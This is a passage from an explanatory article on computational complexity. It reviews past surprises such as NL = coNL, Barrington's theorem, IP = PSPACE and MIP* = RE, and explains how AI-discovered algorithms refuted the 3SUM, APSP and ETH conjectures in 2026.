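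Fortnow agreed that nobody could be completely confident of SETH or Unique Games. But he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon, so the conjectures pointed to the "extreme hardness" of certain tasks. One is computing edit distance in much less than $n^2$ steps. Another is approximating vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few points in a network as possible so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. A simple method uses at most twice the minimum number of points. If Unique Games is true, it is NP-hard to guarantee at most $2-\varepsilon$ times the minimum, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$.

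In the ten years since, the proof of Unique Games has turned the vertex cover result into a theorem that depends only on P ≠ NP. The refutation of SETH has removed the main reason for thinking that edit distance needs about $n^2$ steps, although it didn't provide a faster algorithm. As Vardi feared, the headlines about edit distance misled readers who took them literally.

Fortnow was more relaxed about this, because he thought inaccurate coverage was better than none. Williams disagreed in the comments, saying that inaccurate press was bad, but he added that non-scientists are fascinated by how reductions connect different problems. Those connections don't depend on any conjecture, so the reduction from satisfiability to edit distance remains valid even though OpenAI refuted SETH.

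### Could the question have no provable answer?

A few people in Gasarch's first two polls thought that P versus NP is independent of the usual axioms. If so, those axioms couldn't settle the question, but it would still have an answer. Aaronson pointed out that even if the axioms were inconsistent, a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would either exist or not. In his 2017 survey, he argued that it is reasonable to conjecture that P ≠ NP is both true and provable.

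The known results in this direction concern systems much weaker than ordinary mathematics. *Consistency of circuit lower bounds with bounded theories* (2019) discusses PV, a theory that allows reasoning only with concepts that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute. The paper states the conjecture that PV cannot prove that any particular polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem. If P ≠ NP, the conjecture is trivially true, because no such algorithm exists. If P = NP, the conjecture means that any proof that such an algorithm works must use more powerful concepts. The paper also shows, roughly, that if PV cannot prove circuit lower bounds, then P ≠ NP is consistent with PV.

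Nobody has shown anything similar for the standard axioms of mathematics. If P = NP were true but unprovable from those axioms, Levin's universal search would find satisfying assignments in polynomial time, but nobody could prove this from the axioms.

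## Which beliefs about complexity classes had been overturned by 2025?

Viola and Lipton both cited past surprises when they argued that theorists might be wrong about P versus NP. Most of the examples come from structural conjectures, claims about how complexity classes relate, such as that one contains or equals another. Theorists settled many of these before 2026, some against expectation, and in several cases people wrote down what they had expected.

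### NL = coNL

NL is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve if it may guess. The answer is yes if at least one sequence of guesses leads the machine to accept. A typical problem in NL is whether a network of one-way links has a path from a point $s$ to a point $t$. The machine guesses the path one link at a time and only has to store its current point and the number of steps taken. The class coNL is the same with yes and no exchanged, so NL = coNL means that such a machine can also confirm that there is no path. This looked unlikely because one guessed path is enough to show that $t$ is reachable, while showing that it is unreachable seems to require ruling out every path.

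Impagliazzo and Gao report in *CSE200 Lecture Notes* (2016) that people had conjectured NL ≠ coNL. S. Y. Kuroda asked in 1964 whether the corresponding classes are equal for machines whose memory is as long as the input. Lipton recalls in *We All Guessed Wrong* (2009) that the conventional answer was no, and that everybody knew the problem when he was a graduate student but hardly anyone worked on it. In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved that NL = coNL.

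Their idea, now called inductive counting, works as follows on a network with four points $s, a, b, t$ and the links $s \to a$, $a \to b$, $b \to a$ and $t \to b$, where no path leads from $s$ to $t$. Suppose the machine has already computed that exactly three points are reachable from $s$, counting $s$ itself. For each point except $t$, it guesses whether the point is reachable, and if it guesses yes, it also guesses a path and checks it. If it confirms $s$, $a$ and $b$, it has found all three reachable points, so $t$ is not reachable. If it guesses badly, it confirms fewer than three points and abandons the attempt.

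The machine still has to find the number three. Let $c_d$ be the number of points reachable from $s$ in at most $d$ steps. Only $s$ is reachable in zero steps, so $c_0 = 1$. One step adds $a$, so $c_1 = 2$. To compute $c_2$, the machine goes through every point $v$. Each time, it finds the two points counted in $c_1$ again and checks whether either of them is $v$ or links to $v$.

| Point $v$ | Is it $s$ or $a$? | Link from $s$ or $a$? | Counted in $c_2$? |
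|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| $a$ | Yes | Yes, from $s$ | Yes |
| $b$ | No | Yes, from $a$ | Yes |
| $t$ | No | No | No |

So $c_2 = 3$. Another round gives $c_3 = 3$, and after that the count can't change. The machine never wrongly leaves out $b$, because if it fails to find $a$, it has confirmed only one of the two points it needs, and it stops. At any moment it stores only a few names of points and a few counters, each about $\log n$ bits long. It doesn't store the list of reachable points, but finds them again whenever it needs them.

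Immerman's *Nondeterministic Space is Closed Under Complementation* proved this for every memory bound of at least $\log n$, which also answered Kuroda's question. Immerman had expected the result because Klaus-Jörn Lange, Birgit Jenner and Bernd Kirsig had recently shown that a hierarchy of classes built on NL collapses to its second level. Specialists who followed the latest papers had therefore begun to change their minds before the proof appeared.

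Szelepcsényi was a student in Bratislava who, according to legend, mistook the problem for homework. A commenter on Lipton's post relayed a different account from Branislav Rovan, the thesis adviser. In that account, Rovan showed Szelepcsényi a table of known results in which the entry for this problem was blank, and warned him not to spend time on it.

Lipton points out that the proof uses nothing that was unknown in the 1960s. The belief had survived for more than 20 years largely because few people tested it. He also asks whether a similar method could show that NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have evidence that is quick to check. The obvious attempt fails because the machine has to go through every situation it could reach, and a machine that runs for polynomial time can have exponentially many, compared with only polynomially many for a machine with logarithmic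 memory. Williams's argument that NEXP probably equals coNEXP uses the same counting idea, but with exponential time available.

### Barrington's five states

A branching program reads one input bit at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, called its width. Its only memory is its current state and its position in the program. In *Bounds for Width Two Branching Programs* (1983), Borodin, Dolev and colleagues conjectured that programs of any fixed width need exponential length to compute majority (whether at least half of the input bits are 1). This was a natural guess, because the obvious way to compute majority is to count the 1s, and a program with five states can't count past five. They could prove only much weaker bounds, for width two.

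Barrington's *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986) disproved the conjecture that branching programs of bounded width and polynomial length cannot compute majority. Width 5 and polynomial length are enough to compute anything a polynomial-size Boolean formula can (the class NC¹), including majority.

The construction stores a formula's truth value in how the program shuffles its five states. For each part $F$ of the formula, it builds a program that leaves the states in place if $F$ is false and moves them around a cycle $\sigma$ through all five states if $F$ is true. To handle "$F$ and $G$", it runs four programs in a row, which apply $\sigma$ if $F$ is true, another such cycle $\tau$ if $G$ is true, then $\sigma^{-1}$ if $F$ is true and $\tau^{-1}$ if $G$ is true. If either part is false, the remaining moves cancel. If both are true, the result is $\sigma\tau\sigma^{-1}\tau^{-1}$, which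 is also a cycle through all five states for a suitable choice of $\sigma$ and $\tau$. Negation takes one extra shuffle, and "or" follows from "and" and "not".

Each level of the formula makes the program about four times longer. Every polynomial-size formula has an equivalent one with only $O(\log n)$ levels, so the total length is $4^{O(\log n)}$, which is polynomial. The method fails with four states because repeated combinations of this kind eventually cancel completely.

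Lipton wrote in *Barrington Gets Simple* that most people who had worked on the problem were sure the conjecture was true. In the comments on his post *Surprises in Mathematics and Theory* (2009), he admitted that he too had guessed wrong and put all his effort into proving the conjecture. Beame added in the same comments that several members of a panel on Boolean complexity in Princeton had just named Barrington's theorem the most surprising result in the field.

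### IP = PSPACE and the misleading oracle

The class IP is defined by interactive proofs, in which a fast verifier questions a prover it can't trust. Babai wrote in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990) that it had seemed plausible to him that IP did not contain coNP. That would have meant a prover had no general way to convince a verifier that a formula is unsatisfiable.

The main evidence was an oracle, constructed by Fortnow and Michael Sipser, relative to which coNP is not contained in IP. Strictly, this showed only that no relativizing proof could put coNP inside IP. But Babai called it an "emotional barrier", and Chang, Chor and colleagues recall in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992) that for a while people believed coNP lay outside IP because of such oracles. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues quote John Hopcroft on the general attitude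 in 1984. He said that no problem with opposite answers relative to different oracles had ever been solved, and that people generally took this to mean that the solutions were "beyond the current state of mathematics".

Researchers overcame this barrier within a month. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan announced by email that the permanent has interactive proofs if the verifier can question several provers who cannot confer. The Fortnow–Sipser oracle applied to this result too, so Nisan's method evidently did not relativize. By 11 December Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan had proved the same result with a single prover. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* used this to show that IP contains the entire polynomial hierarchy. On 26 December Adi Shamir announced that IP = PSPACE.

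The new technique turns logical formulas into polynomials. "Not $x$" becomes $1-x$, and "and" becomes multiplication. "$x$ or $y$" then becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$, or $x+y-xy$. At 0 and 1 this polynomial agrees with the formula, so adding up its values over all settings of the variables gives the number of satisfying assignments, which is three for "$x$ or $y$". The prover can convince the verifier of that number as follows:

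1. The prover claims that the total is 3 and sends the polynomial in $x$ that results from adding up over $y$ only. This is $p(x) = x + 1$.
2. The verifier checks that $p(0)+p(1) = 1+2 = 3$. It then picks a random number for $x$, say 5, and asks the prover to justify $p(5) = 6$.
3. The prover sends the polynomial in $y$ for $x = 5$, which is $q(y) = 5 - 4y$. The verifier checks that $q(0)+q(1) = 5+1 = 6$.
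4. The verifier picks a random number for $y$, say 7, and gets $q(7) = -23$. It then works out $x+y-xy$ for itself, finds $5+7-35 = -23$, and accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 4. The true polynomial $x+1$ would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as $2x+1$. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so their values almost always differ at a random $x$. If the verifier picks $x=5$, the prover has to justify 11 when the true value is 6. It must keep sending false polynomials until the last step, where the verifier calculates the answer itself. For a formula of length $n$ with $k$ variables, Babai puts the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim at less than $nk/N$, where $N$ is the number of values the verifier can choose from. A large enough $N$ makes this chance negligible.

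A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the total is zero, so this procedure puts coNP inside IP. Extending it to all of PSPACE requires handling formulas with alternating phrases such as "for every $x$ there is a $y$". "There is" becomes a sum of two values and "for every" becomes a product. But each product can double the polynomial's degree, so after $n$ products the prover might have to send about $2^n$ coefficients. Shamir solved this by renaming the variables after each "for every", so that no variable takes part in more than two products. This keeps the degree proportional to the length of the formula. The other half of IP = PSPACE was already known, since a machine with polynomial memory can try every answer a prover might give.

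The oracle did not prevent this, because an oracle answers questions only about strings of 0s and 1s. It has no value at $x = 5$, and no short formula describes it. Hartmanis and colleagues explain that a compact formula can describe a whole ordinary computation because each step depends on only a few symbols near the machine's reading heads. A question to an oracle depends on an entire string at once.

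They also found that theorists had overlooked a counterexample for years. In 1977 Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant had proved that $t$ steps of computation need only about $t/\log t$ memory, so more problems can be solved with memory $t$ than in time $t$. Relative to some oracles the two are equally powerful, so this theorem doesn't relativize either, although its proof uses little more than simulation and diagonalization.

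### The random oracle hypothesis

Since anyone can design an oracle to favour one answer, Charles Bennett and John Gill had considered a random one, which contains each string with probability 1/2. Their random oracle hypothesis was that any relationship between complexity classes that holds for almost all oracles also holds without an oracle. Most of the results about random oracles fitted what theorists already believed. For example, P ≠ NP relative to almost every oracle.

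Stuart Kurtz soon found counterexamples, but they seemed too artificial to settle the matter. The theorem that IP = PSPACE led to a more natural one. Chang and colleagues considered the problem of deciding whether the oracle contains an odd number of length-$n$ strings. A machine with polynomial memory can check all $2^n$ strings. A verifier can query only polynomially many, so it is unlikely to query any particular string. Adding or removing one string reverses the right answer but barely changes what the verifier does, whatever the prover tells it. For large $n$, the verifier therefore errs on at least a third of oracles, and over infinitely many lengths it almost certainly errs somewhere. So IP ≠ PSPACE for almost all oracles, although the two classes are equal without an oracle. Chang and colleagues also showed that a close relative of IP equals PSPACE relative to every oracle, so a small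 change of definition can reverse a prediction based on random oracles.

This removed an argument for P ≠ NP, since its truth for random oracles is no longer much evidence for it. P = BPP also holds for random oracles, but in the early 1990s Hartmanis and colleagues listed it as an exception to the rule that random oracles agree with what theorists believe. By 2019, however, almost all of Gasarch's experts believed P = BPP, although it was still unproved.

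### Later surprises

The next case here came long after 1992 and concerns matrix rigidity, which Valiant introduced in 1977. A matrix is rigid if lowering its rank (the number of independent rows) by much requires changing many entries. Valiant showed that circuits of linear size and logarithmic depth cannot multiply a vector by a rigid matrix, so an explicit example would have given the kind of lower bound that theorists lack. The favourite candidates were the Walsh–Hadamard matrices, whose $N = 2^n$ rows and columns have $n$-bit labels. An entry is 1 if its row and column labels both have a 1 in an even number of positions, and −1 otherwise.

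Josh Alman and Ryan Williams showed in *Probabilistic Rank and Matrix Rigidity* (2017) that these matrices are not rigid. For every small $\varepsilon > 0$, changing at most $N^{\varepsilon}$ entries in each row lowers the rank to $N^{1-\delta}$, for some $\delta > 0$ that depends on $\varepsilon$. Most pairs of labels share a fairly typical number of 1s. A polynomial of degree slightly below $n/2$ gives the right entry for all those pairs, and has few enough terms that its matrix has low rank. The remaining entries are rare enough to correct separately. Zeev Dvir and Allen Liu later showed that Fourier matrices, another natural candidate, aren't rigid either. Random matrices are almost always rigid, but theorists had been trying to prove rigidity for the best-known examples, which turned out not to be rigid.

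In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that MIP\* = RE. MIP is the version of IP with several provers who can't confer, and Babai, Fortnow and Lund had shown in January 1990 that it equals NEXP. In MIP\* the provers may also share entangled quantum particles, which correlate their answers in ways that are otherwise impossible. At first it was unclear whether entanglement would make the provers more useful or just better at cheating. It makes them more useful, because it enlarges the class from NEXP to RE, which contains the problems whose yes-answers some program can eventually confirm, however long it takes. RE includes the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. In the proof, the provers generate the verifier's questions themselves. This compresses a long interrogation into a much shorter one, and the compression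 can be repeated without limit.

Partial results had given specialists reason to expect that MIP\* was large. In 2019, for example, Natarajan and Wright showed that it is much larger than NEXP. The clearest failed prediction was in pure mathematics, where MIP\* = RE refuted a 1976 conjecture of Alain Connes about infinite-dimensional algebras. If Connes had been right, an algorithm could have approximated the provers' best chance of success to any desired precision by running two searches, one raising a lower bound and the other lowering an upper bound. MIP\* = RE implies that no algorithm can do this.

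The last two cases are about memory. In tree evaluation, the leaves of a binary tree hold values, every other node has a table for combining the two values below it, and the task is to find the value at the top. Stephen Cook and colleagues proposed the problem around 2010 as a way to show that L ≠ P. The obvious method works up from the leaves and, at each level, stores a finished value while it works on the neighbouring branch, which can take about $(\log n)^2$ bits in all. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found an algorithm that needs only about $\log n \cdot \log\log n$ bits. It adds a value to memory that is already storing something else and subtracts it again later, so the same memory can be reused at many levels. Barrington's cancelling shuffles rely on a similar trick. Tree evaluation may still lie outside L, but the algorithm uses only about a factor of $\log\log n$ more memory than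 L allows.

In 2025 Williams used this algorithm to improve the 1977 theorem of Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant. He showed that a multitape Turing machine running for $t$ steps needs only about $\sqrt{t\log t}$ memory. For $t = 10^{12}$, ignoring constants, that is about 6 million cells, whereas the older bound gives 25 billion. Williams cuts the computation into stretches of $b$ steps. In $b$ steps the machine's heads can't move far, so each stretch depends on only a few earlier ones. This turns the computation into a tree with about $t/b$ levels and values of about $b$ bits. The Cook–Mertz algorithm evaluates such a tree with about

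$$b + \frac{t}{b}\log b$$

bits of memory, and $b = \sqrt{t \log t}$ roughly balances the two terms.

Theorists left fewer written predictions about this question than about NL. But the 1977 bound had stood for 48 years, and they knew that the original method could not improve on it. The result also supports one of their expectations, because it means that some problems solvable with memory $s$ need nearly $s^2$ time, which is a small step towards proving P ≠ PSPACE.

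### Expectations that came true

In *NP is Hard*, Fortnow objected to arguing from selected examples, and his objection applies to any list of surprises. He compared such reasoning to believing your lottery ticket will win because other people's have won. He also named three theorems that "surprised no one", although their proofs were surprising.

The first was the proof that primality is in P. Fast methods that use coin tosses had existed since the 1970s, and Gary Miller had found one without coin tosses that works if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast method that needs neither coin tosses nor the hypothesis. They used the fact that if $n$ is prime, the polynomials $(X+a)^n$ and $X^n + a$ have the same coefficients modulo $n$. Comparing all the coefficients would take too long, but they showed that comparing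 the polynomials' remainders on division by $X^r - 1$ is enough, for one small $r$ and a modest number of values of $a$.

The second was undirected connectivity, the path problem for networks whose links run both ways. A random walk solves it with logarithmic memory, and most theorists expected that the randomness was unnecessary. Omer Reingold proved this in 2004 with an algorithm that transforms the network so that any two connected points are only about $\log n$ steps apart, which is close enough for the algorithm to try every route.

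The third was the lower bound for NEXP against a class of circuits called ACC⁰, which came out of Williams's attempts to refute SETH. Williams showed that an algorithm only slightly faster than brute force for the satisfiability of these circuits leads to a lower bound. If small ACC⁰ circuits could solve every problem in NEXP, they could also describe the evidence for yes-answers compactly. The algorithm would then check that evidence faster than the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem permits. Aaronson sees in this work a hint of a duality between algorithms and impossibility proofs.

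Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture in 2019, after Fortnow's post. The sensitivity of a yes/no function is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Nisan and Mario Szegedy had conjectured around 1992 that sensitivity is polynomially related to several other measures of complexity, which were already known to be related to one another. Huang proved that if a set contains more than half the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, one of those corners has at least $\sqrt n$ neighbours in the set. Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial had already shown that such a bound would imply the conjecture. Huang's argument takes about two pages and uses only standard facts about eigenvalues.

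We can't infer how often theorists were wrong from these eight surprises and four confirmations, because people remember surprises more readily. Beame also pointed out in 2009 that some results fit neither group. The PCP theorem of 1992 shows that a verifier can check suitably written proofs by reading only a few randomly chosen bits, and Beame thought that nobody five years earlier could have conceived of it, let alone guessed whether it was true. A fair error rate would require a list of predictions made before the answers were known. Williams's probabilities from 2018 are a rare example, but the questions behind the four listed earlier were all still open at the end of 2025.

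### What the wrong guesses have in common

| Result | Year | Expectation it overturned | Did people underrate algorithms? | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington's theorem | 1986 | Majority needs exponential length at fixed width | Yes | Inside P |
| NL = coNL | 1987 | The classes differ | Yes | Inside P |
| IP = PSPACE | 1989 | IP may not even contain coNP | Yes | Above NP |
| Random oracle hypothesis false | By 1992 | Random oracles predict reality | Indirectly | A method |
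| Walsh–Hadamard matrices not rigid | 2017 | They are rigid | In effect | Inside P |
| MIP\* = RE | 2020 | Connes's conjecture | Partly the reverse | Above NP |
| Tree evaluation | 2024 | About $(\log n)^2$ memory | Yes | Inside P |
| Time $t$ in memory $\sqrt{t\log t}$ | 2025 | Little better than $t/\log t$ | Yes | Time against memory |

Six of the eight cases fit the idea that theorists underrate algorithms, if protocols and matrix decompositions count as algorithms. Williams made a similar point from experience when he explained why he put the probability of P ≠ NP at only 80%. MIP\* = RE fits only partly, because the verifier was more powerful than people had first thought, but those who believed Connes's embedding conjecture were expecting an algorithm that doesn't exist.

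Beame described another error in the opposite direction. Theorists had overrated monotone circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. Valiant had shown that NOT gates hardly help for one family of functions, and theorists took this to mean that they hardly help in general. In 1985 Razborov proved that small monotone circuits can't decide whether the points of a network can all be paired up along its links, although an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm can.

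Errors of this second kind, in which theorists overrate algorithms, would be rare on any list because only a lower bound can expose one, and theorists have few strong lower bounds. This kept the belief that ω = 2 safe from refutation until November 2026. MIP\* = RE could refute an optimistic belief because mathematicians have known since the 1930s how to prove that some problems have no algorithm at all. So the record is good evidence that theorists sometimes underrate algorithms, but it can't show that they overrate them less often.

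The other hypothesis, that the errors concerned classes below or beside P and NP, holds for every case in the table. None of these results gave a faster algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and all of them are compatible with P ≠ NP. But few beliefs about the difficulty of NP-complete problems had been tested by 2025, because hardly anyone could prove anything decisive about them. In 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH, which was a belief about the difficulty of satisfiability, an NP-complete problem.

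Half of the surprises (NL = coNL, Barrington's theorem, tree evaluation and Williams's simulation) show that a computer needs less memory than people had thought. In each case it seemed that a machine would have to store some intermediate result, and the proof showed how to recompute it or store it on top of other data. Because memory can be reused in this way and time can't, these four cases are better reasons to doubt that L differs from NL or P than to doubt that P differs from NP. The two collapses that Fortnow thought possible, L = NL and TC⁰ = NC¹, are also inside P.

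### Was Fortnow right that the surprises had stopped?

Fortnow claimed in the same post that theorists had seen no surprise as big as the early ones since the early 1990s. In 2009, Beame could likewise think of few questions since the mid-1980s on which the conventional wisdom had proved wrong, though IP = PSPACE should probably count as one. Fortnow's claim holds up fairly well for 1992 to early 2018. The result on Walsh–Hadamard matrices was already out by then, but it concerned particular families of matrices and left the relations between the main classes unchanged.

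The claim failed within two years as a reason to expect no more surprises. MIP\* = RE is at least as sweeping as IP = PSPACE, even if the earlier consensus was weaker, and Williams's simulation improved a basic theorem for the first time in almost half a century. In 2018 a forecaster could instead have counted three major surprises in the 47 years since 1971 (Barrington's theorem, NL = coNL and IP = PSPACE), or about one every 16 years. That rate would have been a better guide than the quiet quarter-century alone, though still too low for the next seven years, which brought two.

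## Which hardness conjectures were refuted in 2026?

Algorithms discovered by AI systems refuted four well-known hardness conjectures in October 2026. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published the refutation of the 3SUM and APSP conjectures on 5 October, and OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH, and therefore of SETH, on 26 October. Each time, theorists had underestimated what algorithms could do, as Ryan Williams had warned they might. But none of the new algorithms is known to be faster on inputs of realistic size, and many of the lower bounds derived from these conjectures may still be true.

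### The triangle problem behind 3SUM and APSP

The textbook algorithms take about $n^2$ steps for 3SUM, whose input is a list of numbers, and about $n^3$ for APSP, whose input is a network such as a road map. Known reductions turn both problems into Exact Triangle. In Exact Triangle, every link in a network has a number, and the task is to decide whether three points are all linked to each other by numbers that add up to zero.

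Further reductions remove the numbers by hashing, which sorts them into groups by short codes. This leaves a problem called All-Edges Sparse Triangle, which asks, for each link in a network with relatively few links, whether it belongs to a triangle. Theorists had used such reductions to argue that the triangle problem is hard, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams recall that many considered it one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. But the same reductions also turn a faster algorithm for the triangle problem into faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

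Claude's algorithm solves a lopsided version with $N$ points on the left, $N$ on the right and only $D$ in the middle. A table $X$ has a row for each left-hand point and a column for each middle point, with a 1 wherever the two are linked. A table $Y$ does the same for the middle and right-hand points. Each entry of the matrix product $XY$ counts the middle points linked to both one left-hand point and one right-hand point. If those two points are also linked to each other, the entry is the number of triangles that contain their link. Only the entries for linked pairs matter, and in the main case these are at most $N^2/\sqrt D$ of the $N^2$ entries.

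One obvious way to get these entries was to compute each one separately, which takes $D$ multiplications per entry, or $N^2\sqrt D$ in all. Another was to compute the whole product with fast matrix multiplication, which takes about $N^2$ steps but mostly produces entries that aren't needed. When $N$ is at least $D^{18}$, the new algorithm takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the product.

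### Skipping branches that nobody needs

Strassen's method multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the method can call itself on smaller and smaller blocks. The calls form a tree, with the actual multiplications at its leaves. The top-right entry of the product needs only two of the seven multiplications:

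$$a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) + (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} = a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}.$$

If the other three entries aren't needed, the algorithm can skip the other five branches. That alone saves no multiplications over the schoolbook formula on the right, which also uses two. Skipping branches saves work only if the wanted entries share most of the leaves they need.

This doesn't work well with most known matrix multiplication algorithms. Claude started from Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm for long, thin matrices, which is built on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The identity computes two small rectangular products at once with ten multiplications. Claude changed the algorithm so that it enters a branch only if a wanted entry depends on it.

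Each preparation of the numbers at the leaves involves only $X$ or only $Y$, so the algorithm can do it once per block and use the result many times. This keeps the preparation from taking longer than the multiplications. Each wanted entry has one leaf that no other entry uses, but it shares all its other leaves with many entries. In the simplest version of the proof, the wanted entries together need only about $N^2/D^{1/18}$ leaves, rather than nearly all of them.

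Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, including a better-known one by Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, and failed. Schönhage's identity had been in print for 45 years. The missing step needed no new mathematical theory, as was also true of the 1987 proof that NL = coNL.

This saving, like the resulting one for 3SUM, matters only on impossibly large inputs. Ignoring constants, $D^{0.063}$ reaches 2 only when $D$ is about 60,000, and $N$ must then be at least $D^{18}$, or about $10^{86}$.

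### A shorter proof for 3SUM

By 17 November there was a version of the 3SUM result that doesn't use matrix multiplication, which *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) describes in about five pages. It treats numbers as sets. For example, 5 is 0101 in binary and 10 is 1010. They have no 1 in the same position, so adding them involves no carrying, and the 1s of their sum, 1111, are the 1s of both numbers together. This fails for 5 and 6 (0101 and 0110), which share a 1.

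The algorithm repeatedly scrambles the numbers at random, preserving their sums, until any relevant pair has probably had no 1s in the same position at least once. It keeps only numbers with exactly $t$ ones and looks for sums with exactly $2t$ ones. The problem is then to find which target sets $C$ are the union of one set from each of two collections.

To answer it for one target, the algorithm counts the pairs of sets that both fit inside $C$. It subtracts the pairs that still fit when one position of $C$ is missing, adds back those that fit when two are missing, and so on. This leaves only the pairs that together cover all of $C$. For example, let $C = \{1,2\}$. The pair $\{1\},\{2\}$ fits inside $C$ but not inside $\{1\}$ or $\{2\}$, so it contributes 1. The pair $\{1\},\{1\}$ fits inside both $C$ and $\{1\}$, so it contributes $1 - 1 = 0$. The counts for small sets are the same for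 every target, so the algorithm computes them once and then works through only the larger subsets of each target.

Chan and colleagues' version also refutes the $k$-SUM conjecture for every odd $k$. The conjecture was that finding $k$ numbers that add up to zero, out of $n$ given numbers, takes about $n^{\lceil k/2\rceil}$ steps. In the original, Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not improve on that for any $k$ above 3.

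### What fell with 3SUM and APSP, and what lost its support

Researchers had used the two conjectures to explain why progress on dozens of other problems seemed to have stalled. How the refutations affect each explanation depends on the direction of the reduction. Some problems reduce to 3SUM or APSP, so they now have faster algorithms too. Tree edit distance, the minimum cost of turning one labelled tree into another, now takes $O(n^{2.9995})$ steps when the edit costs are integers of polynomial size. Biologists use it to compare RNA structures. Finding the second-shortest route between two points is also faster, as is packing a knapsack of capacity $t$, which now improves on $t^2$ steps by a factor of a small power of $t$.

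For other problems, theorists had only a reduction from 3SUM or APSP. An example is deciding whether any three of $n$ points in the plane lie on a line. A fast algorithm for this would have given a fast algorithm for 3SUM, but the reverse doesn't follow. Nobody knows a method much faster than the usual $n^2$ time, and 3SUM no longer gives any evidence that one can't exist.

3SUM and APSP had shown signs of weakness that satisfiability had not. A linear decision tree can solve 3SUM with only about $n\log^2 n$ comparisons if each may involve up to six of the numbers. When a list contains no solution, there is also a proof of this that takes only about $n^{1.5}$ steps to check. Alman and Vassilevska Williams pointed out that no such results were known for satisfiability in its general form, and thought that refuting SETH might require other techniques. The refutation came three weeks later and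 did use other techniques, so the lack of such results had been poor evidence for SETH.

### How the new satisfiability algorithm works

OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, without human input, after producing 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. Both algorithms also count satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

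OpenAI's paper contains more than one method. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the one in its main text, which is slightly slower than the headline bound. A formula's solutions are much easier to count when it splits into parts that share no variables. If 100 variables fall into two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, an algorithm can count the solutions for each group and multiply. That takes $2 \times 2^{50}$ trials instead of $2^{100}$. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the main-text method changes the formula until it does, then calculates how much the changes affected the count.

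Dias and Lima illustrate this with a formula small enough to check by hand, $(x \lor y)\land(y \lor z)$. It has five satisfying assignments: four with $y$ true, and one with $y$ false and the other two true. The clauses share $y$, so the formula doesn't split. The algorithm would count the solutions as follows:

1. Turn each clause into a polynomial that is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. These are $1-(1-x)(1-y)$ and $1-(1-y)(1-z)$. Multiplying them and adding up over all eight assignments gives the count, 5.
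2. Add an adjustable number $T$. In the second clause, replace $y$ with $(1-T)y + Tz$. At $T=0$ nothing has changed. At $T=1$ the second clause says "$z$ or $z$", so the formula splits into a part with $x$ and $y$ and a part with only $z$.
3. Compute the total at $T=1$. The first part has three solutions and the second has one, so the total is $3 \times 1 = 3$.
4. Compute how fast the total changes at $T=1$. The answer is −2.
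5. Go back to $T=0$. The total is a polynomial in $T$, and here it is a straight line. A line with height 3 and slope −2 at $T=1$ has height 5 at $T=0$.

Step 4 is the difficult one because the formula splits at $T=1$ but not on either side of it. The slope is the sum, over all assignments, of the first clause's polynomial times $(1-z)(z-y)$, which mixes the two parts again. Since $z(1-z)$ is 0 when $z$ is 0 or 1, $(1-z)(z-y)$ reduces to $-y(1-z)$. The sum then separates into a factor for $x$ and $y$, which equals −2, and a factor for $z$, which equals 1.

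For a large formula the curve is not a straight line, so the algorithm needs several values of $T$ and higher derivatives (such as the rate at which the slope changes). To keep the curve simple, it first uses the sparsification lemma and copies variables until no variable occurs more than three times.

A single value of $T$ also can't cut every connection in a tangled formula. Each part therefore gets a few summaries, such as how many of its variables are true, and clauses in other parts may use those summaries but not the variables themselves. The algorithm tries every combination of summary values. For each value of $T$, the work is roughly

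$$\underbrace{\sum_{j\le q}2^j\binom nj}_{\text{derivatives}}\times\underbrace{(2B+1)^{2\varepsilon n}}_{\text{summaries}}\times\underbrace{2^{2n/r}}_{\text{one part}}$$

for $n$ variables in $r$ parts, with about $q$ derivatives and at most $2\varepsilon n$ summaries that can each take up to $2B+1$ values. Smaller parts are quicker to search but need more summaries, and using fewer values of $T$ means computing more derivatives. OpenAI's construction keeps all three factors below $2^{cn}$ for every fixed $c>0$ once $n$ is large enough. It uses about $\sqrt{\log n}/(\log\log n)^2$ parts. This number grows without limit, so each part contains a shrinking fraction of the variables, and that is enough to refute ETH.

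A refinement based on error-correcting codes gives the same bound for all k-SAT formulas. An appendix reaches the slightly better headline bound by combining small tables of numbers along a network.

Dias and Lima prove that the basic method can't lead to a polynomial-time algorithm. On random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, it almost always takes at least $2^{c\sqrt n}$ steps, for some $c>0$. Their proof doesn't cover the refinement or the method in the appendix.

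### Who has checked the result?

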